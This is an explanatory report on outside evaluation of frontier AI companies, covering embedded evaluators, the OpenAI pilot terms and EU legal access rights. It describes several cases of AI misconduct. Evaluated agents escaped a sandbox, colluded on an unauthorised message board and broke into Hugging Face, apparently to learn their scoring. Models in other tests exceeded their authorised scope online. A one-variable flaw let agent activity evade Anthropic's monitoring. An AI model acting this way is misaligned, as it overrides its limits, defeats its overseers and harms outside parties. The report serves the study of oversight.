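Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage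 and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The access they have in mind includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An evaluator could therefore have white-box access to one model and still fall short of AAL-2. She could study the model in great detail, but she could not learn from its weights how the company's staff use it internally or whether managers had ignored a warning.

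Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when they no longer hold. An agreement could say, for example, that a finding about safeguards lapses when the developer replaces the main filter. The rule would apply to good and bad results alike, so the developer couldn't call an unwelcome finding outdated while still advertising a favourable one from the same month.

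### The case for limits

Developers have a serious argument for restricting all this access, because a leak is permanent, whereas an evaluator can run a missed test later. Besides the risk that weights or descriptions of safeguards are stolen, Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, acknowledge that even with grey-box access a skilled user can work out facts about a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. They also note that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Software cannot prevent this, because she will remember what she has seen.

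Attackers also have reason to target evaluators, who may hold secrets from several companies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

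Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's evidence as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves safety if faster progress elsewhere would make AI more dangerous, but a company would also want to withhold it for purely commercial reasons.

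Like Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with methods such as secure rooms and restricted interfaces, and they add temporary accounts that expire automatically. They are less confident about newer privacy technology, which still needs to become more efficient and easier to run. A company may also have few people who know how to set up the safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, produced a matrix of access types and risks in a project that Google supported. A matrix like this helps the parties discuss the danger of a specific request instead of access in general.

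Security is a good reason for the developer to control who sees sensitive material, where they see it and what they can copy. It is a much weaker reason to control the testers' conclusions, because a statement like "the filter failed in nine of ten attempts" reveals far less than the attempts themselves.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026, both reported by OpenAI (2026), raised a separate worry that the tests themselves could harm outsiders. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, and had switched off their cybersecurity filters. It authorised them to attack only a simulated network, but did not tell them clearly what they could do on the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's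 models. The institute detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

The second incident was a mistake. Irregular, a security company, told models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

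These incidents give developers a strong reason to insist on safe test environments, especially when they lend out models with weaker safeguards. But they don't show that outsiders are more careless than developers. OpenAI linked them to the same broad problem as the Hugging Face incident, in which agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Keeping such tests in-house would therefore not remove the danger.

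OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests, requests for internet access, isolation, monitoring, the conditions for stopping, and the reporting of incidents. An access agreement should cover these points, including what the model may do online and who must be told if it exceeds those limits. If a model then does something dangerous, the developer will find it harder to blame a setup it approved.

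## Placing evaluators inside the company

Even under a generous agreement, an evaluator who works from her own office sees only what the developer sends her. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. If the developer says she tested an old version, or another safeguard would have caught the problem, she may be able to check the claim. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host such evaluators. By December, one of the organisations OpenAI had chosen was publicly complaining about how little it could examine.

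### Risks that arise before a release test

AI companies use their newest models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models, often long before the public can use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use. A model with goals its developer did not intend might run copies of itself outside the company's control, or sabotage the training of its successor. Testing the finished model shortly before release would be too late to prevent either.

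Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in a closed environment called a sandbox. The agents escaped through a security flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says that tests of a final version could not have given warning of the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. An earlier test through an interface might have shown that the model would attack another company, but not that the sandbox had a security flaw or that OpenAI's monitors would miss the escape.

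In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic examining some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made Anthropic's system misclassify the agents' activity, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a replica for METR to test remotely, but METR would then have had to trust that the replica matched a system that keeps changing.

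Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote access sends login details over the internet, and an attacker may steal them from an evaluator with weak security. On site, the evaluator can use the company's own computers in a secure room, much as European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems.

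An embedded evaluator will also see and hear things unrelated to her assessment, so although embedding lowers the risk of theft, it raises the risk that she learns too much. A cooling-off period before she can join a competitor would help. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under a similarly strict rule could be less of a commercial risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

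### GovAI's seven design questions

In a paper for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer before an embedded assessment begins, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models pursue the goals their developer intends | All three, as a minimum |
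| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
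| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; in time, a government if the others fail to act |

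Continuous assessment is the most demanding of these recommendations, but there is a good argument for it. If evaluators leave after six weeks and then publicly report a fault, the developer can say it has since fixed the fault, and nobody outside can check. Evaluators who are still inside the company can test the fix and notice when a later change to the software brings the fault back.

The burden falls mainly on the evaluators. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect that they will have to take staff off other tasks, such as testing models before release. If most skilled evaluators work inside the companies that welcome them, fewer will be free to test the products of companies that don't.

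Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer grant any request for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give the evaluator. The developer would then find it much harder to sustain a later complaint that the evaluator lacked context, because it would have to explain why it had refused any missing information she had requested.

Developers also worry that a court could order them to hand over an embedded evaluator's notes, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, a company that agrees takes on a risk that its rivals avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept this risk, since evaluators are there partly to find improprieties.

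One proposed safeguard, an exit clause, could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes. This would weaken the whole arrangement because, like the veto that Anthropic held over METR's earlier review, it would make a favourable report less convincing evidence. If a company won't take part without an exit clause, the agreement should at least let the evaluator announce that the company has used it.

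### What METR learned in 2026

METR published three pieces of work in 2026 that depended on access few outsiders get. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The first, published in May, was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

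METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of a recent embedded exercise. Apollo cites the report to argue that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The monitoring flaw at Anthropic is an example, since an evaluator could have tested the model indefinitely without finding it.

METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Readers can put more weight on the bad news in the public report than on the absence of worse news, because METR needed each company's approval to include that company's non-public information.

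The second piece of work was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers.

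According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A second team could still recount the agents in the incident from the same transcripts, but the finding about motive is harder to check because it is a claim about cause. The obvious way to test it would be to put the model in a similar situation, tell it exactly how the scoring works, and see whether it still attacks. OpenAI could run this test, but the investigators could not without access to the model.

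Working on site did help the evaluators deal with gaps in what OpenAI first provided. They asked how the company had assembled its datasets and requested a more complete set of transcripts. An outsider who is sent files may never realise that a fuller set exists.

After the incident, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed model development" and had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", in statements that Charnock and colleagues quote. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to host evaluators, who might find a hole in a sandbox before a model does.

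METR's third assessment, published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster, and that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

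Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason fits the finding quite well, because methods that did little to speed up research would be of little use to a rival. But readers can't tell from it how large the effect is.

### From the September pledges to OpenAI's pilots

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as a way to verify that AI developers follow the safety practices they describe. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support without committing to a particular evaluator, date or level of access.

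Apollo Research warned at the end of that month that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the findings little weight in decisions. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, and METR's November assessment shows that Anthropic soon gave outsiders non-public evidence on an important question, but a single assessment can't show whether the company will continue to do so.

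On November 16 OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes the terms of Transluce's pilot in detail.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it will see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
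| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
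| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the internals of models | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

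METR is studying an OpenAI reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments within that run, so it could find failures that OpenAI had not thought to look for. Finding no failures in this run would be little evidence about any other run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring.

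The time available also varies. Apollo planned to send six people for four months, or 24 person-months, compared with three weeks for the METR employee at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access, but have not settled the details.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and OpenAI's staff may well make their models safer as a result. But the work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where outsiders provide skills a developer lacks, so it shouldn't count as a fourth independent opinion on whether the models are safe. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire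 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The pilots did not keep Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The statement is more convincing because Transluce had good reason to be polite about a company that had just given it access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes.

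OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. Both statements can be true even if the evaluators don't have the access an employee has. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to host evaluators.

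### Talking to employees

Access to staff for interviews is one of the main benefits of embedding. Von Arx told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots", and she believed that only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI said that evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees.

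Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. A developer has fair reasons to refuse full access, since the messages will include personal matters and commercial secrets unrelated to safety. But those reasons are weaker for some channels, such as those where engineers discuss the training run that METR is examining. Access to these would expose much less and could show whether anyone had noticed a problem at the time.

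Pre-approving interviewees gives the company some control over what evaluators hear, even if it approves people in good faith. Managers are likely to suggest the people who know a system best, who often built it and believe in it. They might not think of someone on another team who has seen it fail. An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking for a list of everyone who worked on the system in the past six months and choosing whom to interview herself.

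OpenAI's staff had recent reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. News broke at the start of October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

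The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI described the rule it said the researchers had broken and the *Journal* described who had allegedly received the information. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and information leaked to a well-meaning organisation can still reach a competitor or an attacker. Whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly depends on facts missing from both accounts, especially what they shared and whether they had first tried to raise it inside the company.

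Whatever the answer, the dismissals make interviews harder for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may informally tell on-site evaluators things they would not say through official channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. These remarks can be valuable, but an employee may not know whether making them is part of an authorised assessment or against the rules. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with which evaluators, and by promising not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits.

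### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo plans two reports on its pilot, one on what OpenAI's training encourages models to do and one on tests, internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Press accounts can omit this limit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), for example, says that OpenAI "may remove confidential information" from the final report, which could leave readers thinking that OpenAI can remove whatever it wants.

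The limit is still hard to enforce, because unfavourable evidence is often confidential too. A log showing that a monitor failed would embarrass OpenAI and reveal how the monitor works. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them, so it could say that it had seen strong evidence of a failure but could not publish that evidence.

Apollo's evaluators also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two days, the evaluators can look for the gap in the records. If the records are outside their scope, they have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said.

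This rule is sensible because engineers can be wrong, and one person's recollection over lunch is weak evidence for a public accusation. Attestation would also turn a remark into a company statement, which would be harder for OpenAI to disown later. But the rule lets OpenAI keep true information out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers can infer a good deal if Apollo can write "OpenAI would not confirm whether monitoring was continuous in October," but almost nothing if it can write only "OpenAI declined one attestation."

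Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model.

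The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a major restriction, because evaluators wanted to work inside developers partly to examine models the public never sees. OpenAI may have an ordinary commercial reason for the ban, since competitors could learn from the results what it is about to release. But the ban also skews what the public learns. If OpenAI holds back the models that behave worst, Transluce's public findings will cover only the better-behaved ones, and OpenAI's tests might look more reliable than they are. As a compromise, Transluce could publish the results for an internal model once OpenAI releases it or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.

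Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI will not be able to say that its own overseers were unaware of them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend for serious problems, though it would not make much difference unless the committee acted on what it read.

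Transluce can ask for more access as its work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions on them, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and a workspace. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

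### Apollo's complaint about its scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. Apollo considered this too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Researchers at Nightingale said the narrow scope could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Apollo had wanted to cover much more. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

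1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so during internal use.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

OpenAI's November announcement said that Apollo would assess these four claims in two stages. An evaluator who sees one part of one model's training can say something about the first claim, but only for that part, and very little about the third, which concerns everything the model did while company staff were using it.

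EconoTimes reports Meinke's complaint alongside OpenAI's description of the pilot, under which Apollo would get access to models, training records and monitoring information, as well as staff support and computing resources. This description does not answer the complaint, because OpenAI could provide everything on the list and still restrict each item to a single part of one model's training. OpenAI could reply directly by specifying which models, stages of training and periods of internal use Apollo may examine.

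The two sides may have understood the agreement differently from the start. OpenAI's announcement promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and described that access only for the first stage, so OpenAI could argue that it had always planned to provide the rest later. Apollo could answer that the first stage was supposed to include monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged, which sounds like more than one part of training. If OpenAI and Apollo published the written scope and the dates of any changes, readers could see whether OpenAI had narrowed it. The scope would consist mostly of dates, categories and perhaps code names, so publishing it should reveal little about the models.

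Apollo has competing interests here. It wants more access for evaluators in general, and it accepted the pilot knowing that the terms fell short of its own standards. It titled its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which avoids calling the pilot itself an embedded evaluation. But Apollo had also worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies and presumably hopes to do more, so it had something to lose by complaining.

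Outsiders know about the dispute because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. OpenAI deserves some credit for granting them, since a company can avoid such public disputes by forbidding evaluators to discuss their access.

A company might narrow an assessment because its staff are busy, its lawyers are cautious or its systems are hard to open up safely, so the disclosed conditions don't show that OpenAI is hiding a dangerous model. Readers can still work out in advance how much weight to give Apollo's eventual result. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some part of a model's training rewarded it for working against its developer. If there are five parts, each equally likely to be the one at fault, and Apollo examines one of them perfectly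 and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 17%. But if Apollo finds the fault in the part it examined, the narrow scope gives OpenAI no grounds for dismissing the finding.

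## Using legal rights to data and models

Apollo could complain publicly about the limited scope of its work, but only OpenAI could expand it. When access is a legal right, a regulator or a judge decides who may examine what, and a developer that refuses risks a fine or a court order.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a fault once a regulator has ordered disclosure. In the earlier example, a disputed test had flagged 280 sound products and 240 faulty ones, and many companies with sound products withheld their records because of cost or privacy. Suppose a regulator has rejected those reasons and ordered every company to hand over its records. If 5% of the companies with sound products and 40% of those with faulty ones still refuse, the refusals cover 14 sound products and 96 faulty ones. The chance that a refusing company's product is faulty is then about 0.87, even though most companies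 with faulty products obeyed.

| Legal route | Who gets access | To what | Objection it removes | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, public data | Researchers without commercial interests | Material that anyone can see on the platform | "Collecting this broke our rules" | "You can't see what happens in private" |
| EU Digital Services Act, internal data | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Company data on large-scale risks in the EU | "Only we can have the data" | "This would expose our trade secrets" |
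| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | The model itself | "The testers never had proper access" | "We have changed the model since" |
| California and New York laws | Everyone | Documents that the developer publishes | "We never promised that" | "You saw too little to judge" |
| Court discovery | The other side in a lawsuit | Records relevant to the case | "Your examples are atypical" | "Our users never agreed to this" |

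### Public data and the fine against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these services to give data to regulators and to researchers whom a regulator has vetted. They must also give a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public.

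The right to public data has applied since 2023. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules. They may collect only the data they need to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or children. They apply directly to the platform, so the company handles the application first, even if it dislikes the study.

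In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, as Marsh and Seiling explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). The reasons became public in January, when Republicans on a US House committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%, and it mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time.

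X's reasons for rejecting researchers are better evidence of obstruction than a low acceptance rate, which could reflect many poor applications. X turned down researchers from outside the EU, although the law requires only that the research help people understand risks within the EU. It also argued that a study of how bad actors use X was not about X's own systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, and said that X could not turn researchers away just because they had no institutional affiliation. The Commission did not accept every complaint, since it did not find a breach in how long X's access lasted.

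The decision also weakens the objection that researchers broke a platform's rules by scraping. The Commission found that a contractual ban on scraping public data contradicts Article 40 when it applies to researchers who meet the conditions. These researchers don't need permission first, though X may block them until they show they qualify. Such a ruling could have helped AlgorithmWatch in 2021, when Facebook said the group's Instagram project broke a ban on automated collection. It would not have resolved Facebook's other complaint, about the personal data of people who had not agreed to take part, because researchers must still comply with data protection law.

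Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' applications, so both have an interest in wider access. But most of their evidence comes from the Commission's decision. They also say that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's attempts to get data on non-consensual sexualisation. Outsiders studying that subject had to estimate Grok's output from samples.

X has since promised free access, faster screening and new terms that let eligible researchers scrape data. The Commission accepted this plan on July 16, 2026, although an advisory board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit. Until then, researchers can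 best check the changes by applying again and recording how long X takes and what reasons it gives.

In October 2025, the Commission also issued preliminary findings that accuse Meta and TikTok of making it too hard for researchers to get public data. The companies can answer these accusations. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, though a company can avoid one by agreeing to binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission's May 2026 enforcement summary lists only X as having received a final decision and a fine. The Commission has accepted commitments from Meta, but they concern how users report posts and challenge moderation, which is a separate duty from giving researchers data (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

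### Requests for internal data

Researchers have been able to request non-public data since October 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules that the Commission adds to an existing law) took effect. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most requests. A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own EU country or directly to the one where the platform is based.
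2. If she applied at home, that regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The platform's regulator makes the final decision.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which requires the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform may ask for changes on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
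5. The platform and the regulator may go to mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as the request arrives, and quickly, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
6. The researcher gets the data on agreed terms. The regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions.

A platform cannot use either ground in the fourth step to refuse a request because it dislikes the researcher's question or method. When outsiders compared TikTok's hashtags with Instagram's in 2023, they lacked figures such as how often TikTok showed people posts with a political hashtag. A vetted researcher could now request those figures. TikTok could argue that they would reveal how its ranking works, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the researcher analyse them in a secure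 room.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for applicants. One is a commitment to publish the results free of charge, which rules out the kind of veto that Anthropic held over METR's first review. But the conditions also exclude some capable testers. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a freelance journalist would not qualify. They must also be independent of commercial interests, which could be a problem for a group like Common Sense Media that takes money from companies it rates.

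Researchers also have to know what to ask for, which was a problem for the academics in Meta's 2020 election studies. The delegated act tries to solve this by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of their data. According to notes on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, the catalogues are still superficial (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Weller also said that researchers had asked for records of the experiments platforms constantly run on their own features. Similar records of changes to Facebook's algorithm would have helped Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues check how much the platform's emergency measures had affected the election experiment.

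Platforms told the Commission that their data was too sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell data. This weakens the objection about sensitivity for data they already sell, but not for private messages or health information. To address the worry about carelessness, the rules require applicants to describe their security measures in advance.

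So far, the process has produced very little evidence. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, almost 11 months after the process opened, regulators still had not approved any applications, according to Bruns. Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one.

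Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for the data.

Regulators must approve a request before a platform can refuse it, so these delays don't show that platforms are disobeying. Careful vetting also makes it harder for a platform to claim later that the researcher was unqualified. But AI developers often release new models every few months, so by the time a researcher gets the data, the developer may be able to say it describes an old product.

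### Whether the rules cover ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the DSA's strictest rules to a chatbot in its own right. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Grok's public replies were arguably already covered by those rules, because they appear on X, which the Commission had designated earlier.

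It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must assess. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, so OpenAI could argue that ordinary chats fall outside the rules too.

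Whether the designation covers chat would affect the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens. A vetted researcher could ask for the times at which links to parents' accounts became active and alerts were sent, without reading any child's messages. Harm to minors is one of the risks in the DSA, but parental alerts are part of the chat product. If the Commission decides that chat is outside the designation, OpenAI could refuse the request without defending its explanation.

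The right to public data is much less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Article 40 also doesn't clearly entitle a researcher to run a model. She could use logs to find out how often an alert failed last spring, but she might need to test the version that was running then to find out why.

OpenAI could challenge the designation in court. Zalando and Amazon both challenged theirs, lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to Peers. Amazon won a temporary delay to its duty to publish information about advertisers, but a higher court overturned it. A lawsuit alone may therefore not delay OpenAI's duties for long.

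### The EU's power to test AI models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, as well as the products people build with them. Stricter rules apply to models powerful enough to pose systemic risks. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model either to investigate a systemic risk or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The Office can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

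The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, including by fining a developer that refuses access to its model. This power is the strongest answer in any of these laws to the complaint that a tester saw too little, because the Office can ask for whatever access the test requires. It can also choose an expert the developer wouldn't have invited. Outside researchers can't demand an evaluation, but a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a danger, so it makes sense for a researcher with worrying results to send them to the panel. If the Office does investigate, confidentiality rules may keep much of the evidence from the public.

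Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developer makes this comparison first, although the AI Office can question it.
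- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do this work, but developers could come to rely on it routinely. To judge whether a developer really tried, readers can check when it published the call, what it offered to pay, who applied and why it rejected them. A call that opens two weeks before a release and offers only black-box access will attract few good applicants.

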